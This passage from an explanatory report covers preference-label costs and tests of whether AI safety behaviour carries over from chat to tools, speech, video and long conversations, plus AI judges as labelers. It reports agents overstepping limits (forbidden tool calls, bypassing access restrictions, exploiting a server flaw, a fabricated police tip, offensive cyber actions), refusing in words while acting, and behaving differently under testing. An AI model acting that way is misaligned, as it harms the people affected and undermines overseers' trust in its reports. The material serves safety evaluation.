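The largest text collections, however, contain few judgments that anyone paid for. Liu and colleagues kept 26 million of their 40 million preference pairs and used models for most of the checking. *When Weak LLMs Speak with Confidence, Preference Alignment Gets Stronger* (2026) describes the Stanford Human Preferences dataset, whose 385,000 labels come from Reddit users' votes on comments.

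For agents, *Mobile GUI Agent Privacy Personalization with Trajectory Induced Preference Optimization* (2026) reports 302 phone trajectories, paired to contrast a user who puts privacy first with one who puts convenience first. Eight annotators spent about 320 hours on them, including the time spent carrying out the tasks on a phone.

| Format | Collection | Size | Source of the verdicts |
|---|---|---|---|
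| Short text | Liu and colleagues | 26 million pairs | Mostly models |
| Short text | *WorldPM* | 15 million pairs | Forum votes |
| Short text | Stiennon and colleagues | 64,832 comparisons | Paid raters |
| Speech | *SpeechJudge* | 99,000 pairs | Paid raters |
| Music | Ma and colleagues | 4,027 pairs | Recruited annotators |
| Video | *GenRM-Flow* | 84,597 pairs | Trained annotators |
| Long documents | Kim and colleagues | 130 book summaries | People who had read the books |
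| Agent trajectories | *Mobile GUI Agent Privacy Personalization* | 302 trajectories | Annotators playing two kinds of user |

Excluding forum votes and model verdicts, the largest speech and video collections in the table are bigger than the largest text collection, while those for long documents and agent trajectories are much smaller. This fits the cost estimates, in which labeling speech costs about as much as labeling text and labeling trajectories costs far more. But each of these collections is a single project, and text has many more projects. The labels also measure different things, since a speech label may record only which voice sounds more natural.

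Public counts of agent labels will probably rise faster than the amount of human judgment behind them. In *Aligning Agents via Planning* (2026), for example, a panel of three models scored the trajectories, and people checked only a sample of the resulting pairs.

In the worked example, the best split gives text 26 times as many labels as agents, so even a clear shortage of labels would not prove that developers had divided their money badly.

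### Other explanations for the shortage

Wang, Huo and colleagues (2026) write in *MSRL* that labeling large new multimodal datasets is prohibitively expensive, and they started training their reward model on 400,000 text examples instead. Ji and colleagues also cite the difficulty and cost of annotation. Both teams were proposing methods that need fewer labels, so they had a reason to emphasize the cost.

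Ji and colleagues provide evidence that some audio labels cost more than listening time alone suggests. When ten annotators compared 100 pairs for each task, they agreed 73% of the time on text answers but only 59% on generated audio. If their mistakes were independent, a single rater was right about 84% of the time for text and 71% for audio. Matching one text rater would then take a majority vote of five audio raters. The need for extra raters could explain a shortage of labels for music and sound effects better than the small price gap for spoken answers does.

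But agent labels could also be scarce because people mostly used AI models for chat until recently. Anthropic has said that most of the alignment training data for its Claude 4 models was chat, which would have been reasonable if most use was chat too. Suppose 95% of use was chat and each format's importance was proportional to its use. The best split of $1 million would then have bought about 1,190 agent labels, rising to 2,380 once agents made up half of use. A developer that never updated its split would have too few agent labels because its priorities were out of date, even if it could have afforded more.

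Agents are also new. *Toward Native Multimodal Modeling* (2026), a survey, describes preference datasets as established for images, with similar ideas spreading to video, emerging for audio, and increasingly used for agents. Newness may explain much of the shortage for agents, but it is a poor explanation for audio, which Stiennon and colleagues already suggested as a next step in 2020.

The late arrival of training tools is a better explanation for audio, at least outside the large companies. In late 2024, Ji and colleagues believed that theirs was the only software framework that could apply RLHF to Qwen2-Audio, an open model that answers questions about sound. Other teams had little reason to buy labels they could not easily train on. But Qwen2-Audio's developers had already trained it on preference pairs, so the lack of public tools did not stop a company that could build its own.

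Text also has an advantage unrelated to the price of labels. Forums collected millions of votes on written answers for their own purposes, and researchers could reuse them. No comparable public record exists of people reviewing an agent's work and voting on whether it should have asked before making a payment.

Cost is probably a major reason labels are scarce for long documents and long agent runs, where a single judgment can take an hour and some researchers have left out the longest cases to save money. For speech, low demand and the late arrival of tools seem at least as important as cost. To see what explains its own shortage of agent labels, a developer can compare how many it bought before and after customers began to use agents heavily. If the number hardly changed while the labeling budget grew, cost or habit is a more likely explanation than low demand.

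## Testing whether good behaviour carries over to other formats

Good behaviour learned from text may carry over to agents, so a shortage of agent labels doesn't prove that an agent behaves badly. A developer can check with a matched-request test, giving a model the same request in short text and in another format and comparing what it does. Results so far vary widely. Refusals of harmful requests carried over well to speech in one large test but badly to tool use in another, and neither test shows whether missing labels were the cause.

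### How to run the test

Suppose a bank's assistant refuses in chat to move a customer's money without authorization. The bank wants to know whether the assistant will still refuse once it can make transfers.

1. Write a few hundred chat requests that would break the rule, and note which ones the model handles correctly. If it often fails even in chat, the problem isn't specific to a format.
2. Restate each request for the other format and change as little as possible. Here, the tester gives the model a transfer tool connected to fake accounts.
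3. Score actions as well as words. An assistant that sends the money and then writes that it cannot help has failed.
4. Include harmless requests, such as transfers that the customer has authorized. Otherwise a model that never transfers anything would look perfectly safe.
5. Report failures as a share of the requests that the model passed in text.

Models can answer the same request differently on different runs, so some failures would appear without any change of format. Suppose the assistant passes 180 of 200 requests in chat, but makes an unauthorized transfer on 27 of those 180 (15%) once it has the tool. If it also fails 9 of the 180 (5%) when the tester repeats them in chat, 5 of the 15 percentage points are ordinary variation, and only the other 10 are evidence of a gap between the formats.

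Ruling out rare failures takes many requests. A tester who sees no failures in 300 requests can be 95% confident that the true failure rate is below about 1%, provided the requests aren't near-copies of one another.

### Refusals in chat and actions with tools

Gupta and colleagues followed most of these steps and found that models made unsafe tool calls on 10% to 52% of the harmful requests they had refused in chat. The 2,304 prompts cover finance, healthcare, education and law, and half are harmless. Each request comes in three versions: plain chat, chat with tools, and chat with tools plus wording that pressures the model. The researchers check the tool calls against twenty fixed rules, which flag, for example, a call that requests protected data or lacks a required approval.

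Qwen3-14B had the largest gap. It refused 75.3% of the 384 harmful requests in chat. With tools and no added pressure, it made unsafe calls on 51.9% of the requests it had refused in chat and about 62% of those it had not. A refusal in chat was therefore a weak predictor of what this model would do with tools.

The table gives the same comparison for all five models. The last column follows from the published overall rates.

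| Model | Harmful requests refused in chat | Unsafe calls on refused requests | Unsafe calls on the other requests |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-14B | 75% | 52% | 62% |
| Mistral-7B | 44% | 29% | 41% |
| Llama-3.1-70B | 76% | 23% | 48% |
| Gemma-3-27B | 63% | 13% | 24% |
| Command-R-7B | 67% | 10% | 14% |

Every model was less likely to make an unsafe call if it had refused the request in chat, so some of the good behaviour may carry over. For Llama and Gemma, the risk was roughly half as high when they had refused in chat.

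Command-R's low rate of unsafe tool calls is misleading, because it is partly a result of the model rarely calling tools at all. Command-R called a tool on only 11% of harmful requests, and all of those calls were unsafe. It used a tool on only 40% of harmless requests, compared with 83% for Llama.

The scoring is also more lenient for tool runs than for chat answers. A chat answer passes only if the model refuses, but a tool run passes whenever it contains no forbidden call, even if the model gives harmful advice in its text.

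Adding pressure made little difference for most models, but the system prompt (the developer's standing instructions) often mattered a lot. Explicit safety reminders cut the failure rate on refused requests from 25% to 3% for Gemma and from 37% to 11% for Llama, though Qwen3-14B still failed on 39%. If a few sentences of instruction nearly eliminate a model's unsafe calls, the model was probably already capable of behaving well, so under-alignment describes the problem better than lack of skill.

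### The refusal signal inside the model

Gupta and colleagues also looked for the cause inside the models. As a language model processes a prompt, each of its layers produces a long list of numbers. They averaged these numbers over harmful chat requests and over harmless ones, then took the difference between the two averages as the "harmful" direction. They used how strongly a new prompt moved the model's numbers in that direction as a refusal signal.

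When tools were available, the signal for harmful requests fell in every model except Llama. A weaker signal also predicted unsafe tool calls. When a run with an unsafe call was compared with a run without one, the unsafe run had the weaker signal 76% to 86% of the time, depending on the model.

To test whether the weak signal caused the unsafe calls, the researchers reset it in each tool run to its level in the matching chat run. This prevented 90% of Gemma's unsafe calls, but only 13% of Llama's and 20% to 34% of those made by the other three models.

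Most of the improvement came from models that stopped using tools. Restoring the signal removed 24 of every 100 unsafe calls by Qwen3-14B, but the model made no call in 15 of those cases and a safe call in only 9. When models with a restored signal still called a tool, 80% to 96% of the calls were unsafe. The signal seems to affect whether a model acts much more than how safely it acts. Raising it further isn't a practical fix, because in Mistral and Llama the strength that removed nearly all unsafe calls also removed 87% to 90% of the calls on harmless requests.

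The name "refusal signal" also fits some models better than others, since Qwen3-14B and Gemma refused more often when the researchers removed it. The rest of the gap could come from refusal-related activity elsewhere in the model, or from the different wording of the tool prompts.

A signal that works in chat could weaken when the model uses tools because raters mostly judged chat, or because the training data contained few tool calls of any kind. The finding therefore does little to identify the cause.

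### Refusing in words while acting

*Mind the GAP* (Cartagena and Teixeira, 2026) tested six larger models in six regulated fields. It scored words and actions within the same run, although Gupta and colleagues later described it as comparing a chat version of each request with a tool version. A run counts towards the gap if the model makes a forbidden tool call and then refuses in its final message. The measure therefore shows whether a refusal is reliable evidence of what an agent did, not whether the model would have refused in plain chat.

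When the system prompt encouraged tool use, 79% of the runs in which GPT-5.2 refused in words also contained a forbidden call, compared with 7% for Claude Sonnet 4.5. When the prompt gave a safety reminder instead, the rates ranged from 1% for Claude to 31% for DeepSeek V3.2. Some of these agents may have looked up the records and then withheld them, which is less harmful than leaking them, but the lookup was already forbidden.

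The system prompt changed the results enormously. The table shows the share of runs with no forbidden call.

| Model | Safety reminder | Neutral prompt | Encouraged to use tools |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 95% | 80% | 74% |
| GPT-5.2 | 73% | 31% | 16% |
| Kimi K2.5 | 64% | 30% | 25% |
| GLM-4.7 | 60% | 23% | 15% |
| Grok 4.1 Fast | 57% | 33% | 24% |
| DeepSeek V3.2 | 38% | 21% | 50% |

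A developer that tested GPT-5.2 only with the safety reminder would badly overestimate how safe it is for a customer who wrote a different prompt. The absolute rates don't reflect ordinary use well, though, because five of the seven harmful scenarios in each field used jailbreaks, which are techniques for getting around a model's refusals.

Differences between the models also depend heavily on how often they use tools. Claude made no tool calls in 74% of runs with the neutral prompt. In runs with at least one call, each of the six models avoided forbidden calls only 11% to 24% of the time. DeepSeek oddly improved when encouraged to use tools because its average number of calls fell from 3.4 to 1.8 per run.

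The researchers also tried a program that blocked forbidden calls. It reduced leaks of personal data with the neutral prompt by 6 to 31 percentage points, but the models attempted forbidden calls about as often as before. A tester who counts only completed actions could therefore conclude that a model behaves well when the program is just blocking its forbidden calls.

This kind of test is cheap to run. All 17,496 planned runs cost about $120 in computing fees, roughly a third of the price of one trajectory label in the earlier worked example. Writing the scenarios and scoring rules takes far more work, but a developer can reuse them for every new model.

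### Spoken requests

*VoxSafeBench* (Wang, Liu and colleagues, 2026) tested eight speech model variants in English and Chinese. The models received the same requests in text, in clean speech, and in speech with varied voices and background sounds, except GPT-4o-Audio, which received only the spoken versions.

Refusals carried over with little loss. Without jailbreaks, the open models and GPT-4o-Audio refused over 91% of openly harmful requests. Gemini-3-Pro refused 82.5% of them in English text and 92.1% in clean speech.

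Protection of secrets, by contrast, carried over poorly from text to speech. The benchmark's rules forbid a model from restating credentials such as account numbers, even when asked to repeat, format or save them. Gemini-3-Pro broke this rule in 23.9% of written cases, 77.7% of clean speech cases and 81.2% of varied speech cases.

Those rates cover all cases, but they set a lower limit on how often the model failed in speech on cases it had passed in text. It passed 76.1% of the written cases. Even if every case that failed in text also failed in varied speech, another 57.3% of all cases must have failed only in speech, which is 75% of the cases it had passed.

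Mishearing is probably not the main reason. The related model Gemini-3-Flash correctly detected sensitive information in 98.0% of the English cases in clean speech, yet leaked 88.8% of it. But a developer might reasonably want a voice assistant to read an account number back to the customer who just gave it. The change counts as under-alignment only if the developer's standard forbids that.

The open models leaked credentials in 67% to 82% of written cases and slightly less often in speech. This is a general problem with keeping secrets, rather than the gap between formats that a matched-request test is designed to detect.

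*Evaluation of Audio Language Models for Fairness, Safety, and Security* (2026) found smaller differences. Phi-4 tended to give more toxic answers to spoken prompts and Qwen2 to written ones, so a developer can't assume that speech is always the weaker format.

#### Risks that only the sound reveals

Wang and colleagues also tested requests whose words are harmless but whose sound should change the answer. In one, a child asks how to use a power drill, and the model should notice the child's voice and suggest getting an adult's help. GPT-4o-Audio answered all such requests as if an adult had asked. Gemini-3-Pro took the child's voice into account 39.5% of the time.

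When the researchers wrote into the transcript that the speaker was a child, text models responded appropriately 92.5% of the time. That figure is based on the safest result from three text models, so it doesn't compare each speech model's own responses to audio and text. But the strongest speech models could usually identify the cue when asked directly, which suggests that they often detected it but failed to act on it.

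Replacing synthetic voices with human recordings made little difference. When a child was audible in the background, for example, the average share of responses that took the child into account rose only from 19.2% to 21.6%.

Raters who read only transcripts would have no reason to mark down an answer that ignored the child. Text-only labels would likely lead to this failure, but the test didn't vary the labels, so it cannot confirm that they caused it.

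A text model judged the answers in *VoxSafeBench*, so the scores don't cover the tone of a spoken reply.

#### Harmless spoken controls

Spoken tests need harmless controls that sound similar to the harmful requests. *SARSteer* (2025) paired spoken harmful questions with harmless ones worded almost identically, which reveals whether a model refuses because of a single alarming word.

Background sound can also change what a request means. In one example from *AOR-Bench* (2026), which tests whether audio models refuse too much, the words seem harmful until the background sounds reveal an emergency response. A control that kept the words but removed the background would therefore test a different request.

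### Images and video

The evidence for video is weaker. *OutSafe-Bench* (2025) found that most models had their highest risk scores on video and were more reliable with text, but the video items may have been harder. *Jailbreaking Multimodal Large Language Models using Multi-Clip Video* (Kang, Sun and colleagues, 2026) found that, across eight models, safeguards failed more often with video than with still images.

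Research on images offers a parallel to the refusal signal in agents. *Transfer Safety Awareness for Cross-Modal Safety Drift in Multimodal Large Language Models* (2026) found that openly harmful text reliably set off internal activity linked to refusal, while risky combinations of image and text often did not. When the researchers took this activity from text requests the models had refused and added it to image cases the models had failed to refuse, refusal scores rose. At some layers, the added activity affected risky inputs more than harmless ones.

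This is more encouraging than the results with tools. It suggests that a model may already have learned a useful refusal from text, but that the image fails to trigger it. A higher refusal score is only a step towards a correct answer. These experiments also used still images, so video would need its own test.

### Long conversations

Long conversations, like agent trajectories, are expensive to label because the rater has to know what came before. *Evaluating Language Model Safety Across Long Adversarial Conversations* (Salmani and Lewis, 2026) points out that most safety training instead uses short, single requests and feedback on isolated answers.

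In August 2025, the parents of a 16-year-old who had died by suicide sued OpenAI. OpenAI's *Helping people when they need it most* (2025) referred to recent cases of people using ChatGPT during acute crises. The next day, a spokesperson acknowledged that safeguards such as directing people to crisis helplines worked best in short exchanges and could become less reliable in long ones, where "parts of the model's safety training may degrade", according to Gizmodo's *OpenAI Admits Safety Controls ‘Degrade,’ As Wrongful Death Lawsuit Grabs Headlines*.

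Salmani and Lewis found that three open models gave fewer safe replies as conversations went on. A second copy of each model played a user who kept pursuing the same harmful goal, and a safety classifier judged every reply. The share of safe replies fell from 85–100% at the first reply to 38–61% at the sixth and 15–44% at the fifty-first.

The user's messages generally became less openly harmful as the conversations went on, so more extreme requests don't explain the decline. But the study used only two harmful requests and no human judges, and it did not separate the effect of conversation length from that of the user's persistence. A better-matched test would make the harmful request after 50 turns of ordinary conversation and compare the answer with the one the model gives to the same request at the start.

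*TAF-MED* (2026) suggests that persistence can matter even in short conversations. It covers 4,000 conversations in which users said they meant to treat their own medical problems. Of the 2,915 that began with a safe answer, 61% later contained an unsafe one, and 87% of those failures came at the second turn. For these requests, testing a single follow-up would have caught most of the failures.

Length doesn't always make answers worse, either. In *Is Length Really A Liability?* (2026), Phi-4 became more accurate as conversations grew longer, while Qwen2.5 became less accurate if the conversations contained misleading material.

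Later OpenAI models appear to do better. The Decoder reports that OpenAI found an updated GPT-5 was over 95% reliable in long, challenging conversations. Its score on suicide-related responses rose from 77% to 91%. These results don't compare the same requests in short and long conversations, so they can't show whether the gap has closed. OpenAI was still working on the problem in May 2026, when its *Helping ChatGPT better recognize context in sensitive conversations* (2026) announced updates for risks that emerge gradually.

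### Agent incidents disclosed in October 2026

Agents have also misbehaved on real systems. Anthropic's *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (October 9, 2026) describes four kinds of behaviour. Claude models used a basic software flaw to run commands on a server, submitted sensitive forms, worked around restrictions on data that required a token or a fee, and used link-shortening services to get past limits on a web tool. Some of the websites involved belonged to US government agencies. Anthropic judged the real-world impact to be minimal.

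In one case reported in IANS's *Anthropic says Claude AI took unintended actions on US government websites* (2026), Claude Haiku 4.5 sent a police department a tip about a homicide and wrote that it recalled seeing someone who matched the description.

A week later, *OpenAI discloses four more rogue AI incidents* (Forlini, 2026) reported four more cases from OpenAI, involving financial, medical and government data. OpenAI rated two of the new cases "critical" but did not discover or disclose them until months after they happened.

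The incidents show that models can behave badly outside benchmarks, but counting incidents doesn't give a failure rate. The late discoveries also suggest that others may remain undiscovered. The incidents don't establish that scarce labels were the cause, since an agent could have learned to push past obstacles from training that rewarded finished tasks.

A developer can turn an incident into a matched-request test, which compares how a model handles similar requests in chat and as an agent. For the police tip, the developer could ask the model in chat to write a witness statement about an event it never saw. If the model refuses, the developer can give it the original task on a copy of the website, along with harmless forms that it should submit. Repeated failures on the website would be evidence that the model's good behaviour in chat doesn't carry over to its actions, which the incident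 alone can't show.

### Other explanations for a gap

When prompts differ in wording as well as format, the wording can cause a gap that seems to come from the format. In Gupta and colleagues' tool prompts, for example, a model might treat a tool's name as an instruction. Cartagena and Teixeira tested for this by naming the tools in half of their prompts and giving only the goal in the rest. Five of the six models showed no significant difference. GPT-5.2's overall result changed by 10 percentage points, and the direction depended on the field. A tester can go further by running the exact tool prompt in chat with the tools removed.

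Tests need to check separately whether a model is less skilled in a given format. For speech, *Evaluation of Audio Language Models for Fairness, Safety, and Security* reports refusal rates that account for whether the model understood the prompt. For agents, the harmless controls show whether the model can use its tools properly.

Memory is another skill to test in long tasks. In a post on models that work for long periods, OpenAI wrote that its models were worse at remembering instructions during long runs, and that training them to remember kept them aligned for longer. A tester could ask an agent late in a run to restate the limits the user set. If it can't, it has forgotten them, but if it can and still exceeds them, forgetting is probably not the cause.

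The software that runs an agent can also change how the agent behaves. In *CLAWSAFETY*, Wei, Zhang and colleagues (2026) found that one model's failure rate rose from 40.0% to 48.6% when they moved the model to a different agent framework.

Scoring errors matter most when failures are rare. Gupta and colleagues used rules that flagged 1.4% to 3.4% of tool runs on harmless requests. If the rules also wrongly flagged 3.4% of runs on harmful requests, false alarms could account for about 10 of Qwen3-14B's 150 failures, but 9 of Command-R's 25. Cartagena and Teixeira's rules flagged 3.8% of harmless runs overall and 14.2% of DeepSeek's. Fixed rules can also miss violations that nobody anticipated, so people should read a sample of the runs that pass.

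A model may also behave differently if it suspects it is being tested. Cartagena and Teixeira's fake tools returned private records without asking for a login, which may look less realistic than a question in chat. Such a model might be more careful because it expects someone to check, or less careful because it assumes no one can be hurt.

Anthropic examined the second possibility after Claude models attacked real systems during cybersecurity exercises. It edited a transcript to make it clearer that the setting was real. Claude Mythos 5 acknowledged a greater possibility of real harm but still took offensive actions, so a belief that nothing was real could not fully explain its behaviour. A tester can similarly make the fake accounts and websites more realistic and check whether the failure rate changes.

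## Replacing human labels with a model's judgments

A developer that finds a gap between formats may need more labels in the weaker format than it can pay people to produce. It can instead use AI feedback, in which a second model, the judge, provides the labels. A judge can review an agent's entire run for less than a dollar. But the developer can check the judge's accuracy only against human labels, which are scarcest in the formats where it most needs the judge.

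### From written principles to a reward model

Anthropic's Constitutional AI (2022) was an early version of the method. To make a model less harmful, it replaced human raters in four steps:

1. People wrote a list of principles, for instance that the model should choose the less harmful response.
2. The model in training wrote two responses to a prompt.
3. A judge model read both responses along with one of the principles, and chose between them.
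4. A reward model learned to predict these choices, and reinforcement learning then worked as it does in RLHF.

Anthropic kept human labels for helpfulness, but for harmlessness, people influenced the labels only through the principles. Raters' random mistakes partly cancel out over thousands of labels, while a model that misapplies a principle may make the same mistake every time.

In 2023 Google researchers trained models to write short summaries, using reinforcement learning from either AI or human feedback. People preferred both models' summaries to those of a model without reinforcement learning about 70% of the time, and liked the two about equally. The researchers estimated that a label cost $0.06 from a model and $0.67 from a person, though both prices are now out of date.

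Some projects skip the reward model. In *VideoGen-Agent* (2026), Gemini 3.1 Pro scored generated videos directly during training, so any error in its scores became an error in the reward.

### What a judge costs in each format

Model providers charge by the token, so a model judge, like a human rater, costs more when the material is longer. In *OSWorld-Pro*, Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) had judges label every step of 305 trajectories of agents using a computer. The average trajectory took about 145,000 input tokens. Labeling all of them cost from $9.53 with the cheapest judge to $249.60 with the most accurate, or 3 to 82 cents per trajectory.

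Human annotators spent 5 to 20 hours on each task, and more than 5,000 hours in total. At $20 an hour, that would cost over $100,000, about 400 times as much as the most expensive judge.

The published bills imply that the cheapest judge cost about $0.20 per million input tokens. At that rate, reading a 1,000-token comparison of two short answers would cost 0.02 cents. Reading the average trajectory would cost about 145 times as much, close to the ratio of 135 for human labels in the earlier worked example. But both costs are so small that the ratio hardly matters. The 2,380 trajectory labels that took 84% of the $1 million budget in that example would cost about $74 with this judge.

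The price of having a model judge a video depends heavily on how the developer presents the video. Zhu and Gligorić (2026), in *Paying for Too Many Tokens?*, had GPT-4o-mini classify TikTok videos that averaged 62 seconds. Sending one frame per second cost $0.34 per video, while combining 16 frames into a single grid image cost $0.007, about 50 times less. A single frame used nearly as many tokens as a grid, so the number of images largely determined the price. With Gemini, which accepts video directly, the full video used only about seven times as many tokens as the grid.

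Gemini identified a video's topic about as well from the grid as from the full video, with 87% correct. But a model judging from a grid misses the same things as human raters who see only still frames, so a grid can safely replace the full video only for labels that don't depend on movement, sound or brief events.

*Reading Between the Frames of Multimodal Drivelology* (2026) used a model to grade written explanations of videos. The model received each whole video with its soundtrack, and each judgment cost $0.0027. Judging the sound alone should cost less, since the video frames made up most of the input.

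### How often judges agree with people

Model judges are not always worse outside text. The fairest comparison uses the same judge for every format, as *Modality Maturity Index* (Patel, Hupkes and Strader, 2026) does with Gemini 3 Flash. The model and human annotators judged whether 1,499 outputs were correct, and their verdicts matched on 70.9% of texts, 66.5% of images, 73.6% of audio clips and 74.4% of videos. After correction for chance, agreement was highest for audio and slightly lower for video than for text.

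Some of the disagreement arose because the judge used a rubric that the people never saw. More worryingly, the judge often accepted image or video edits that did not stay true to the original, even though it had the original to compare.

Other tests cover one format each. For speech, *SpeechCritic* (Huo, Mehta and colleagues, 2026) had listeners choose between two Japanese versions of an English recording, and *DRAMA-Eval* (2026) compared generated scenes with real recordings of several speakers. *Loupe* (2026) and *VibeVideoBench* (2026) collected preferences between generated videos, and *AVENUE* (2026) covers edited videos with sound. *iPrefBench* (2026) checked a judge's verdicts on phone agents against a list of criteria.

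| Format | Judgment | Judge's agreement with people | Agreement between people | Source |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Speech | Better of two recordings | 71% | 86% | Huo and colleagues |
| Speech | Generated or real scene preferred | 66–82%, by aspect | – | *DRAMA-Eval* |
| Video | Better of two videos | 88% | – | *Loupe* |
| Video | Better of two videos | 73% | – | *VibeVideoBench* |
| Video | Better of two videos | 72–100%, by category | – | *VideoGen-Agent* |
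| Video with sound | Better of two edits | 67% | 71% | *AVENUE* |
| Agent trajectories | Whether the agent met a criterion | 96% | – | *iPrefBench* |
| Agent trajectories | Whether the agent completed a subgoal | 94% | 96% | Wang and colleagues |

The 86% for speech overstates how well listeners agree, because it compares each listener with a majority of three that includes their own vote. Three people guessing at random would score 75% on that measure. If listeners' mistakes were independent, a listener outside the three would match the majority about 78% of the time. The judge's shortfall would then be about 6 points instead of 15.

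The video results vary partly because some pairs are much closer than others. In *VibeVideoBench*, agreement fell to 63% for the one-third of pairs that the judges scored nearly equally. In *VideoGen-Agent*, agreement was lowest for videos that depended on specialized knowledge of a procedure.

There is less evidence that a model's judgments can replace human labels for long documents. The models that Patel and colleagues tested produced no documents to grade. The automated grader that Patwardhan and colleagues built agreed with experts 66% of the time on professional work, including reports and spreadsheets, while the experts agreed with each other 71% of the time. In 2024, Kim and colleagues tried several models as checkers of book summaries. None matched the readers' verdicts well, and they were especially poor at detecting false claims. Newer models may do better, but a developer should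 test that before using one to label long documents.

The judge in *iPrefBench* agreed with people 95% of the time on whether an agent had asked the user for information it needed. This is encouraging for developers who want a model to label whether agents ask permission. Showing the judge the full run seems to help. In *iOSWorld* (2026), a judge that assessed each step separately was more lenient than people and agreed with them less than a judge that saw the full run.

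Judges are much worse at finding the step where a run went wrong. In *Executable Prefix Values for Locating Agent Failures* (2026), four judges chose exactly the same step in only 3 of 57 trajectories, although at least two judges were within one step of each other in 56. People also find this hard, so adding judges may not identify the step.

### What a judge fails to see or hear

*Humanity's First Exam* (Kelly, Kementsietsidis and colleagues, 2026) tested 18 recent models on 544 questions that people find easy, some with still images and some with text only. Visual perception errors accounted for 73% of the wrong answers. Models most often misjudged a position, direction or path, or miscounted objects. They also often struggled with partly hidden or overlapping objects.

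The researchers had chosen questions that at least one model got wrong, so 73% is not an estimate for everyday use. A model assigned the causes, although a second model arrived at almost the same share. The models were also answering questions, which is a different task from judging another model's output. Still, a judge that cannot count tickets in a screenshot cannot tell whether an agent bought the right number, and a judge that has trouble with overlapping shapes cannot reliably mark down a video in which a dog's legs pass through each other.

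Paying for more reasoning may not help. When Kelly and colleagues reduced Gemini 4 Carbon's reasoning effort from high to low, its consistency score fell by 42 points on mathematical and algorithmic questions but by only 3 on vision. Choosing a better judge can make more difference, as on vision, where GPT-6.2 Astra scored 90% and Claude Fable 5.2 scored 62%.

A developer can test for this with little effort by asking a candidate judge how many objects an image contains, or which of two objects is in front. People took a median of one minute to answer such visual questions. A judge that gets them wrong should not grade outputs where those details matter.

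*OSWorld-Pro* found that models judging agents were weakest at telling whether a subgoal was possible. On a scale where 100 is perfect, the best judge scored 94 for recognizing completed subgoals but only 62 for feasibility, where human reviewers scored 92. It called a subgoal impossible in 5% of cases, while people did so in 15%. Reasoning lowered the judge's feasibility score, which was 67.5 without it.

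This mistake could train an agent to behave badly. Suppose an agent cannot open a file without a password and correctly stops. If the judge wrongly labels the task as possible, it may score this agent lower than one that kept trying to get around the restriction.

#### Tone of voice

In *Do Audio Language Models Use Paralinguistic Evidence?*, Miller, Chandra and Saligrama (2026) tested whether model judges respond to tone. They kept the words of a conversation fixed and changed how the user spoke them. In one version, the user became frustrated at different points in two recordings, and the right reply depended on what had caused the frustration. People chose the right reply 88% to 94% of the time, while the best model judge did so 54.5% of the time, barely above chance.

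On single utterances, the best judge scored 65%, about the same as the median person. The researchers tested models up to Gemini 3 Pro, so newer ones may do better. Some failures had causes other than mishearing the emotion. Gemini 3 Pro failed the full task in 26% of the cases where it identified the emotion and could choose the right reply when told the emotion in writing. A developer should therefore test a judge on the full task as well as on recognizing emotion in speech.

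Judges can also respond to sounds that shouldn't matter. *Louder, Longer, Livelier* (2026) tested how changes such as loudness affect speech judges. It also found that one judge's preferences shifted by 10 to 15 percentage points depending on which recording came first. The researchers averaged its verdicts over both orders, which removes that bias but requires judging each pair twice.

### How many human checks a judge needs

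Suppose people would approve 70% of an agent's runs and a model judge approves 80%. To detect this 10-point bias, the developer has people check a random sample of runs the judge has also labeled. If the judge is unbiased, it should be too lenient about as often as it is too strict.

Let d be the share of runs on which they disagree and δ the size of the bias. For an 80% chance of detecting the bias at the usual 5% significance level, the number of runs to check is roughly

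$$n \approx \frac{7.85 \, d}{\delta^2}$$

If the judge disagrees with the human labels on 20% of runs, detecting a 10-point bias takes about 157 checks. In a typical sample that size, the judge would be too lenient on about 24 runs and too strict on 8. With 30% disagreement, detection takes about 236 checks. Detecting a 5-point bias takes four times as many checks as a 10-point one.

At the illustrative prices used earlier, 157 checks cost about $410 for short text and $55,000 for agent trajectories, and they cover only one behaviour. A judge that is fair about whether an agent finished its task may be too lenient about unauthorized payments, and the developer needs a sample of relevant runs to find out. The 2,380 agent labels from the best split of $1 million would be enough to check 15 behaviours separately, with almost none left for training. Raters can check several behaviours in the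 same set of runs by answering a question about each, but rare behaviours will still need their own samples.

Smaller checks are common. *iPrefBench* used 100 trajectories and *VideoGen-Agent* used 100 pairs of videos. If a judge disagrees with people on 20% of runs, a developer who checks 100 runs would miss a 10-point bias about 39% of the time. The judge in *iPrefBench* disagreed with people on only about 4% of verdicts, so its overall bias in that sample was at most about 4 points. But it could still have been wrong every time on a criterion that made up 4% of the verdicts.

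Unreliable raters can make a good judge look biased. Suppose careful reviewers would approve 70% of runs, but a single rater is right only 82% of the time, the rate implied by the agreement on professional work. That rater will approve about 63% of runs, so a perfect judge will seem 7 points too lenient. The checks therefore need enough raters that their combined verdict is more reliable than the judge's, which makes the checks even more expensive.

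Asking a second model to check the first is much cheaper but gives weaker evidence, because both models can miss the same errors. In *Executable Prefix Values for Locating Agent Failures*, two GPT-6 judges agreed with each other far more often than with judges from other model families.

#### Correct rankings with wrong verdicts

A biased judge can still rank systems correctly. The speech judge in *REAL* (2026) ranked four voice generators in the same order as people did, but it underestimated one system's win rate by 14.6 percentage points and overestimated another's by 13.4. A developer looking only for the best generator would have had no reason to notice these errors.

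*VibeVideoBench* likewise found that judges ranked systems almost exactly as people did over hundreds of tasks, but were too unreliable to give rewards for single videos without extra safeguards. A high correlation with human rankings is therefore poor evidence that a judge's labels are good enough for training.

Human checks can correct an average more easily than individual labels. Zhu and Gligorić used a small human-labeled sample to estimate the judge's error and correct its overall figure. Their judge put 10.7% of videos in the "funny videos" category when the true share was 5.0%. With 100 human labels, the corrected estimate was 7.0%. This method suits a developer that wants to know how often its agents misbehave. It doesn't show which labels are wrong, so a model trained on them would still learn the judge's mistakes.

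### Sending doubtful cases to people

A mixed scheme uses a judge for most labels and people for the ones it is likely to get wrong. The rule for giving clear audio pairs fewer raters uses the same idea. Xu, Chakraborty and colleagues (2025), in *RLTHF*, developed a version for short text that works in rounds:

1. A general-purpose model, GPT-4o in the main experiments, labels every pair of answers according to written criteria.
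2. A reward model trains on those labels and then scores the same pairs.
3. The system ranks the pairs by how strongly the reward model agrees with each label. Strong agreement suggests an easy case, while disagreement suggests a mistake.
4. The system reverses the labels that the reward model contradicts most strongly, and people label the next most doubtful pairs.
5. A new reward model trains on the human labels, counted four times each, and on the labels that look safe. It leaves out many of the uncertain ones.

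After several rounds, the final reward model relabels the whole dataset. The researchers worked on a random quarter of the data, so each round needed human labels for only 1% of the full dataset.

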